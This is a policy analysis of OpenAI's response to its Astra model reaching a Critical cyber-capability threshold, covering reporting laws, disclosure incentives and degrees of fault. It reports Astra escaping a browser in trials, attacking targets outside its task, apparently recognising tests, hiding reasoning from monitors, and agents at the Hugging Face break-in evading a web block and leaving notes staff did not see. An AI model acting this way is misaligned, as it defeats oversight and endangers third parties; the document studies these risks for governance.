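| 18 August | Preliminary evidence of Critical | Many jobs are still paused, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run is on hold |
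| 28 August | No new announcement | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | It continues to hold back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Critical | It releases Astra, with limits on advanced cyber work |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. The new controls included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It continued whatever work on the model already met the new requirements.

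On 18 August OpenAI said that some of Astra's training and evaluations already met the requirements, but that a significant number of jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued so that researchers could check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards before starting the largest one. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous.

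OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later and says it first put new safety and security requirements in place. It also says the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. It resumed this training, its most ambitious, four days before it publicly confirmed that the existing model was Critical.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

The most important evidence came from the expert-led trials against a browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not suggest ideas or direct its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took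 another 12 hours. Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

These trials partly fit the definition of Critical, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws with almost no human help. But the definition requires "many" targets and the trials covered only two, so the rating also depends on wider evidence. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful attacks used unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

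OpenAI's Critical rating seems right, even though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could argue from these results that the model was still slightly below Critical. But the definition does not give a precise number of targets, and Irregular's tests only show what Astra did under particular conditions, so a determined attacker might get more from it. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an often hostile review on the forum LessWrong, also agrees with the rating.

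### The decision to release

After confirming the crossing, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It prepared an internal report on them, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The system card contains only a summary of that report, because some details could help attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company had ever broadly released.

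OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses other systems to monitor for misuse and for harmful actions by the model itself, and allows only approved users to do the most advanced cyber work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get around the refusals, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If ten such attempts had independent results, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 per cent. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards.

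It is harder to tell whether Astra would cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The LessWrong review argues that a sudden fall to zero is worrying, because Astra may have recognised the test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, also thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

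The UK AI Security Institute obtained a less reassuring result in simulated hacking exercises. The review quotes its finding that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that these exercises, too, were simulations, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real system. On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

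This evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra was safer than Sol for ordinary work. It gives weaker support to the claim that the risk of severe harm was low enough, because Astra was also much more capable than Sol and better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. The restrictions on advanced cyber work reduce the risk of misuse by customers more clearly than any test of the model's character does.

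### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The answer depends first on when the duty to halt began. The framework covers models that have reached Critical and models OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but it has no separate rule for a model that might already have reached it. On a narrow reading, OpenAI had no duty to halt until it confirmed the crossing on 1 September, and by then it believed its safeguards were sufficient.

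That reading would make the halt nearly useless, because a developer could finish most of its work on a model before completing the tests that triggered the rule. OpenAI did not publicly rely on that reading. Axios and Forlini both treated the slowdown as required by the framework.

If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI had to halt completely unless it had already specified a Critical standard. It had been tightening security since the July break-in, and it must have had some requirements by 7 August, since it paused the work that did not meet them. A generous reader could conclude that this was enough to let the remaining work continue. But on 18 August OpenAI was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, while some Astra training continued. If those requirements were incomplete on 7 August, continuing that training breached the framework's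 wording.

OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its text. Stopping the least secure work first and restarting it under stronger controls probably removed more danger per day of delay than a complete halt would have. But nobody outside the company can check whether it stopped enough. Outsiders could have compared the list of paused work with a published Critical standard, but OpenAI had not finished the promised revision of its framework. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

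The cause of the two-week pause also matters for judging whether the threshold worked. OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe (*OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns*, 2026). OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

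The threshold was the reason for the pauses in non-compliant Astra work, the wider monitoring and part of the later delay, but not for the whole slowdown. OpenAI was already repairing its research systems when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical, and nobody knows how much work it would have stopped without the break-in. Some reports oversimplified the connection between the threshold and the slowdown. Forlini, for example, wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, two weeks before the company confirmed it.

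Outside observers were mostly pleased that OpenAI had slowed down but unsure whether it had slowed down enough. Toner considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Freedman called it a legitimate effort, but told Axios that its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in, which made the new protections hard to judge. None of them had the internal records needed for an audit.

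A breach might also have few legal consequences. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but says it includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt is one of these voluntary practices, unless the newer document also includes that duty.

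The harshest criticism, made in the LessWrong review, is that OpenAI used its next model before anyone could have known whether it was aligned. The review quotes OpenAI's statement that it had been training this new internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run. Four days later, the company set about 10,000 agents based on the model to work on a famous mathematical problem, and they finished on 5 September. The review also argues that pauses mean little if a company can surpass its last model within days of restarting.

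Mathematics is a much safer task than hacking, and speed alone does not show that OpenAI skipped a check. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and a more capable successor to Astra was an obvious candidate. OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that Astra models must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted access after that before most employees could use them as coding agents. If a new model can do important work four days into training, those checks have to apply to its early checkpoints as well as the finished version.

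## Who must be told, and how soon

OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra publicly and told the US government that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official described to Axios as voluntary. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require notice when a developer trains with a large amount of compute, releases a model, or learns that one has caused serious harm. A developer whose unreleased model becomes dangerous but hasn't hurt anyone may not have to tell anybody promptly.

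### The duties in December 2026

The main rules come from two European instruments, two American state laws, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six AI companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI has also published what it will report.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | 2 weeks | Trade secrets stay confidential, but the Commission lists the models publicly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
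| EU code of practice | Release, a serious incident, or a material change in the model's risk | EU AI Office | By release; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Reports go to the AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident; assessment of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; every 3 months for assessments | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
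| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; every 3 months for assessments | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | No duty to report a crossing | Company board, for auditors' reports | None | Left to the company | None |
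| OpenAI's framework | An incident that the law makes reportable | The authorities the law names | As the law requires | Public safety report at launch | State fines for breaking its own framework |

Only the EU AI Act requires developers to give notice when they cross a threshold, and that threshold is an amount of training compute. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the European Commission should usually receive the notice before the run ends. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. It has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026.

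The code of practice requires more of the companies that have signed it. They must send the AI Office, a part of the Commission, a report on each model's risks by the time they release it. Their frameworks must also estimate when they expect to develop a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, which is the closest thing in these rules to advance notice of a capability crossing. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property.

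After release, a developer may have to update its report. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. That could happen if further training changed the model's abilities, or if OpenAI connected the model to its own systems in a way that increased the risk. The company also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, but it may skip one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

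California's law works differently. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes developers report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
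- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to draw it out doesn't count.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer writes to the state with another reasonable schedule. Developers can leave many things unreported between summaries, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

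SB 53's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though the state encourages reports about smaller ones. If Sam McCandlish is right that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, Anthropic would not have to tell California about even a deadly incident involving one of those models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so developers gain little by delaying a formal conclusion. They also need the agreement of New York's new office to submit the summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the office can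 add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require notice of dangerous abilities without passing another law.

Both states require every developer of a model above the compute limit to report incidents, but they fine only large developers. A small company with a dangerous model would break the law if it failed to report an incident, but it would not be fined.

Federal arrangements are voluntary. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Accord asks companies to track their models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, set up a dedicated team for safety controls, hire an outside auditor and form an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports. People inside the company and an outside auditor it pays would therefore learn of a crossing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*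 (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December.

The government can also test models before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before launch, with protection for their confidential information. An official might learn of a crossing this way, but only if the company chose to take part and was planning a launch.

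OpenAI's governance framework adds little to the law. The company promises to analyse each incident, decide whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for a report, and meet the deadline, but it does not promise to report every threshold crossing. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the governance framework contains no duty to halt development, and it allows development to continue when OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI names the governance framework as the one California's law requires, so the state would have difficulty fining the company merely for continuing to train a model after it reached the Critical level.

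### Astra as a test case

Astra's threshold crossing was almost certainly not a critical safety incident under California law. Nobody died or was injured, and no one is known to have taken the weights. The experts who watched Astra break out of a browser had asked it to try, so it was not deceiving them.

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part, comes closer to being reportable. Deutscher notes that the model responsible had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web, and OpenAI's agents had also been leaving notes for one another where staff did not look. OpenAI had to report this if it amounts to deception, if nobody designed the tests to produce it, and if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. All three conditions are open to argument, so a law that depends on them may leave the state uninformed about the kind of event it was written for.

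The California and New York laws define incidents almost entirely by harm, though legislators seem to have wanted broader reporting. Both laws' findings justify incident reports partly as a way to help the government if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. Under these definitions, a developer could confirm that a model had such capabilities months before there was anything to report.

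California's quarterly summaries would eventually fill some of this gap. If OpenAI had sent one on 1 August, the next would have been due on 1 November, about two months after it released Astra. It is unclear how much that summary would have contained, because OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, mainly where a model might get around human oversight.

The European rules would have required two notices. Astra's training presumably passed 10^25 operations well before August, so the Commission should have known that the model existed. The second notice, a report on the model's risks, was due by the launch on 3 September. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offence in that report has the same definition as Critical, so the report should have disclosed the crossing to the AI Office, but only at about the time the public could use the model. The Accord did not yet exist, and it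 would not have required OpenAI to notify anyone outside the company.

Even a law that made crossings reportable would need to settle when the deadline starts to run. If the existing deadlines had applied to Astra's crossing, OpenAI would have had to report by these dates:

| What starts the period | Date | With California's 15 days | With New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out a crossing | 6 August | 21 August | 9 August |
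| OpenAI announces preliminary evidence | 18 August | 2 September | 21 August |
| OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical | 1 September | 16 September | 4 September |

If the clock started only at a firm conclusion that the model had crossed the threshold, both the 72-hour and the 15-day deadlines would have fallen after the release. The starting point matters more here than which deadline applies. Starting the clock at serious doubt would fit OpenAI's own practice, since its governance framework describes treating models as over a threshold when the company could not rule this out.

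A developer and an outside evaluator sometimes disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but did not publish this view until November. A reporting rule could require a developer to pass such an assessment to the government even if the developer disagreed with it, so that the government learns of the dispute in time to act.

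### Proposals to report abilities directly

Several authors have proposed rules for reporting dangers before any harm occurs. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues adapt a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Under their proposal, anyone who finds a dangerous ability in an AI model would send the evidence to a central coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies or companies able to reduce the danger. Reporting could be compulsory for some finders and voluntary for others.

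A software maker can usually remove a flaw, and then the secret loses its value. But nobody can reliably remove an ability from a model that others can reproduce, so defenders have to protect whatever the model might attack. For a hacking ability, they might repair the flaws it can find, which could take weeks. For a biological ability, they might need better screening of DNA orders or new stocks of medicine, which take much longer. To be equally useful, notice therefore has to come earlier for biology than for cybersecurity.

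*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to government, other developers and civil society, adjusting the contents for each recipient. A security agency might need details of a test that a rival should not see, while another developer might only need to know that a common safeguard had failed. This avoids setting one level of secrecy for everything, but somebody must decide who sees what. If the developer decides, it can withhold embarrassing information by citing security.

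*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes more detailed triggers for a project in which the American government itself builds advanced AI. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The list's reporting thresholds would be well below the level at which the project would have to pause, and they would be very conservative until the science of testing improves.

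The gap between the two levels gives people time to act, as a developer's safety margin does. It also makes honest reporting easier, because the developer has to admit only that a model is approaching the danger, rather than that the model passed the limit before the developer was prepared.

Scheduled reports can go through ordinary channels, but a report of an unexpected ability may need a faster one. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the example of CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In the system's first year, delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version would probably save less time, because testers take days to understand a result and sending the message takes only minutes.

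Her proposal is harder to apply to private companies. Staff in a government project report to people who already have the authority to stop the project. A company reports to an outsider that may restrict or fine it, so it has more reason to withhold information. President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, came closer to her proposal. It required companies to notify the government of planned training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of certain safety tests. But as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it did not require particular tests or a report when a particular ability appeared.

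### Public or confidential notice

OpenAI said it announced its doubts about Astra because transparency with the public and with people who work on safety and security was important. The announcement warned companies that run important systems to expect stronger attacks. It also let outsiders ask whether OpenAI was following its framework, which they could not have done if only officials had known.

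A general warning is not enough for a browser maker, which needs to know which flaw the model used. Nobody should publish that flaw before the fix is ready. The details that help defenders most also help attackers most, so the developer should send them confidentially to the browser maker and the relevant agency. In a public notice, the developer can describe the kind of ability the model has, how confident it is in that finding, and the steps it is taking, without revealing a method.

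OpenAI's announcement may have helped thieves by revealing where to look for weights to steal and, because some of the work was not yet fully secured, giving them some reason to hurry. Delaying the announcement briefly, until the weights were secure, would have reduced this risk. The risk would not justify months of silence, because capable intelligence services probably already know which companies are worth attacking.

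News of a crossing can also lead rivals to work harder on an ability they now know is within reach. This effect was probably small for Astra, since OpenAI released the model less than a month later and rivals could then examine it themselves. It would be more serious for a model that a company planned to keep internal for a year. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate, because announcing that a model is dangerously powerful may attract customers and investors. Unlike most readers of a press release, a regulator that receives the underlying test results can tell whether the warning is real.

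A weakness of confidential notice is that the public cannot see whether the recipient acts on it. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. But only a handful of companies train models of this size, so if the report describes an incident in any detail, readers will guess which company was involved. If it leaves out that detail, it may be too vague to be useful.

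The two kinds of notice work best in sequence. The developer first sends the government its test results within a few days of serious doubt, and gives the makers of affected products the information they need for repairs. It then publishes a short statement after a fixed period, perhaps two or three weeks, unless the government gives a written reason for a delay. The period has to be set in advance because a company and a friendly agency could otherwise keep agreeing to delay.

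The public may also learn of a crossing through securities law, which generally requires a company that sells shares to tell investors about facts that could greatly affect its value. Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. But these rules are meant to protect investors, so filings may omit a danger that would cost the company little.

### Whether it pays to look

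A developer that knows of a crossing can report it or hide it. If it cares only about its own costs, it reports when

cost of reporting < chance of being found out × penalty for hiding

Suppose that a company would lose 10 by reporting, through delays and bad publicity, and that the penalty for hiding is 100. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding is 5, so the company does better by hiding. The rule could make reporting the better choice by raising the penalty above 200 or the chance of discovery above 10 per cent. It could also do so by reducing the loss from reporting to 2, even if the authorities were no better at catching anyone.

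California's fine is far too small by this measure. If a report led to an investigation like the one after the Hugging Face break-in, the computing alone might cost $4 million or more, according to the experts' estimate. Even a company certain to be caught would save money by not reporting and paying the $1 million fine. The European maximum would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, so even a 5 per cent chance of discovery has an expected cost of $15 million. But neither penalty currently applies to hiding a capability crossing as such. Companies also care about lawsuits, staff and reputation, which may well matter more to them than the state's fine.

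A worse problem is that if the duty to report begins only when a developer knows its model has crossed the threshold, the developer can avoid the duty by not testing. Suppose a test costs 1 and there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Reporting now costs 2, and the other figures are as before.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Test, and report a crossing | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 |
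| Test, and hide a crossing | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |
| Don't test, with no penalty for this | 0 |
| Don't test, with a penalty of 3 and a 90% chance of discovery | 2.7 |

If reporting places little burden on developers, they are better off reporting a crossed threshold than concealing it, but they are better off still if they never test for one. A separate penalty for failing to test removes that advantage. It can be small because an auditor can detect a missing test just by asking for the results. Concealment needs a much larger penalty because hidden results are much harder to find.

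The figures don't account for the company's own reasons to test. A developer that runs a model inside its own network needs to know whether the model can break out. OpenAI found Astra's abilities because it looked for them, even though it faced no fine for not looking. The danger that a company won't test is greater when an ability would hurt only outsiders, or when the company is short of money and close to a launch.

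Existing law only partly addresses the problem. New York's "reasonable belief" standard covers a developer that has the evidence and refuses to draw the conclusion, but not one that never gathered the evidence. Both states can fine a large developer that skips a test promised in its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can avoid fines by promising less. A fixed minimum of testing would close this gap if it also covered elicitation, since a company could otherwise run an easy test once and file the reassuring result.

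California does not count deceptive behaviour as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, so developers can look hard for such behaviour without creating incidents they must report. But the state may never hear about the best evidence of deception. A separate, lighter duty to report test results, with no suggestion of fault, would give officials that evidence without discouraging developers from looking for it.

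### Safe harbours in aviation and environmental law

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for those who promptly report their own breach. This need not weaken deterrence, even though it seems to reward wrongdoing. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can charge those who confess slightly less than the expected penalty for hiding (just under 5 in the example above). Violators then choose to confess, while anyone thinking of breaking the rule still faces almost the same expected penalty as before.

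American pilots have been able to report safety problems to a body other than their regulator for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a reporting programme, then handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

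Under NASA's system, a pilot who makes an unintentional mistake has ten days to report it. NASA removes the names and shares the lesson. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it normally waives the fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot use it.

The system has collected more than two million reports, so it evidently gets people to come forward. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to establish, because flying became much safer over the same period for many reasons, including better aircraft and training. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a mistake happens.

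Anonymity protects pilots better than it would protect AI developers. Thousands of airline crews make similar small errors, so NASA can remove a name from a report and still publish something useful. Only a few companies could have had a model like Astra, and any informative account of it would identify OpenAI. AI reporting could still follow aviation in separating the body that collects reports from the body that punishes, but in California the attorney general can both receive incident reports and sue over violations.

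Environmental law offers a closer comparison, because the reports come from companies. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75 per cent. Either way, the company must come forward before the EPA was likely to find out, and it may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

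Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) examined facilities that used the policy. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later complied better and improved their environmental performance. The EPA also shifted inspections away from them, which seems to have been justified. This is encouraging, but the companies volunteered, and they may have been about to improve anyway.

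Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico reached a less favourable conclusion in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). The violations that companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. A similar rule for AI could produce many reports of tests finished three days late and few of dangerous models continuing to train. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) suggests that enforcement is part of the remedy, since facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A safe harbour therefore seems to add to enforcement rather than replace it.

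The conditions used in environmental enforcement would suit AI with some changes. Twenty-one days to report is too long when a company can go from doubt to release in four weeks, so a few days would be better. The developer would have to put the missing safeguards in place before continuing the work. It would also have to give up the advantage it gained, for instance by delaying the model's release for as long as it had trained without those safeguards. Companies that knew about the crossing and waited should not get a reduced penalty, though applying this rule depends on how regulators judge fault. Neither state law offers such a reduction, but both base the fine on the severity of the violation, so an official could take a prompt report into account.

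### Whistleblowers

Someone inside the company nearly always knows about a crossing before any regulator does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than either auditors or the federal securities regulator. If 30 employees know about a hidden crossing, and each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one will. In the calculation above, that alone makes hiding the crossing more costly than reporting it at a cost of 10.

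California's law protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see an alarming result may not be protected. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

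An employee who wanted to report a crossing like Astra's would also have to show a specific and substantial danger, because the crossing itself broke no law. Someone who has seen only part of the evidence may not be sure there is such a danger, and OpenAI itself was not sure. Hastings-Woodhouse objects to a similar test in an American law for defence contractors. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely, which would cover an employee who had good grounds for worry but turned out to be wrong.

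She would also create a channel for dissent inside the project, where a representative argues the employee's case so that the employee can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. For a private developer, this could settle many disagreements about test results before anyone needed to go to the authorities. It would work only if the people deciding complaints were independent of those with a launch date to meet. The board committees in the White House Accord might be able to decide these complaints, if employees could reach them without going through management.

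## Accident, negligence and deliberate breach

A reduced penalty for honest mistakes is useful only if someone can tell which mistakes were honest. A model that crossed a threshold by accident may be identical to one whose developer planned the crossing, so the evidence has to come from what people at the company knew and did. Courts have long distinguished degrees of fault, and most of their distinctions also apply to training runs.

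### Degrees of fault

| Degree of fault | What the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless accident | A breach was possible but unlikely | Took reasonable care, and the breach happened anyway |
| Negligence | Less than a careful developer would have realised | Left out a reasonable precaution |
| Recklessness | There was a substantial risk of a breach | Went ahead without a good reason |
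| Wilful blindness | A breach was highly probable | Deliberately avoided finding out |
| Defection | It was breaking the agreement | Broke it to gain an advantage |

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which has shaped the criminal law of many US states, defines recklessness as knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence as failing to notice one that a reasonable person would have noticed. A developer was negligent if its testers never thought of fine-tuning a model on hacking tasks and a competent team would have done so. Managers were reckless if they had read a forecast that the model would probably cross the threshold and started the run without safeguards.

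The US Supreme Court set out two conditions for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. A developer would do much the same if it hired an outside evaluator and withheld the checkpoint that had alarmed its own staff.

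Whether a knowing breach counts as defection depends on the company's motive. A company that knowingly runs an unprotected model for one more hour to stop a cyberattack has committed a breach without defecting.

Knowledge is also spread unevenly through a company. An engineer may see an alarming result days before the chief executive hears about it. The law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, and this seems right for AI developers, because otherwise leaders could protect themselves by asking not to be told.

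### The Hand formula

Negligence depends on how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to compare the cost with the reduction in expected harm:

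B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose better elicitation would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The reduction is worth $10 million, so a developer that skips the work is negligent.

The formula works well for barges because harbours have records of how often barges break loose, but nobody has such records for AI disasters. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, and estimates of how much a precaution reduces its probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand, the precaution is worth between $1 million and $1 billion. A delay that costs $100 million could therefore cost 100 times what it is worth, or only a tenth. If the harm includes the deaths of most people, any dollar value put on it is arbitrary, and the formula can justify almost any precaution, including never training the model.

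A company's incentives are also weaker than the formula implies. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

A regulator can still use the formula to work out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a precaution. A $2 million test to prevent a $1 trillion harm is worth running if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than two in a million. A developer would struggle to show that a serious test of a powerful model achieves less than that. The formula therefore gives fairly clear guidance on cheap precautions and very little on expensive ones, such as stopping development for a year.

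Courts also look at what others in the trade do, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners had not installed radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt available equipment. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse weak elicitation by showing that its rivals' elicitation was equally weak.

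### When a state breaks a treaty without fault

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility under international law in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches an international obligation. The definition does not mention intention or carelessness, so a state can be responsible for a blameless breach unless the treaty makes fault part of the obligation.

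The articles allow some excuses. The closest to an accident is force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it "materially impossible" to comply. The standard example is a military aircraft that a storm blows into another country's airspace. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. When the impossibility ends, the state must comply again, and it may still owe compensation for the damage.

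A surprising training run would almost never qualify as force majeure. The state or company chose to start the run and could have trained a smaller model, tested more often or stopped earlier, so compliance was at most difficult, not impossible. A government that signs an agreement about unexpected crossings can also hardly claim that one was unforeseen, and it has arguably accepted the risk. The excuse might apply if a foreign intruder seized control of a data centre and continued a run that its operators had tried to stop, but it would fail if poor security had helped the intruder.

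Most large training runs belong to private companies, whose acts do not usually count as acts of the state unless the state directs or controls them. Whether a crossing puts the state in breach of a treaty therefore depends on how the treaty words the state's own duty. If the state must guarantee that no run on its territory crosses a threshold without protections in place, every such crossing is a breach. If it must take all reasonable steps to prevent such crossings, the breach depends on whether the government was negligent in its laws and inspections.

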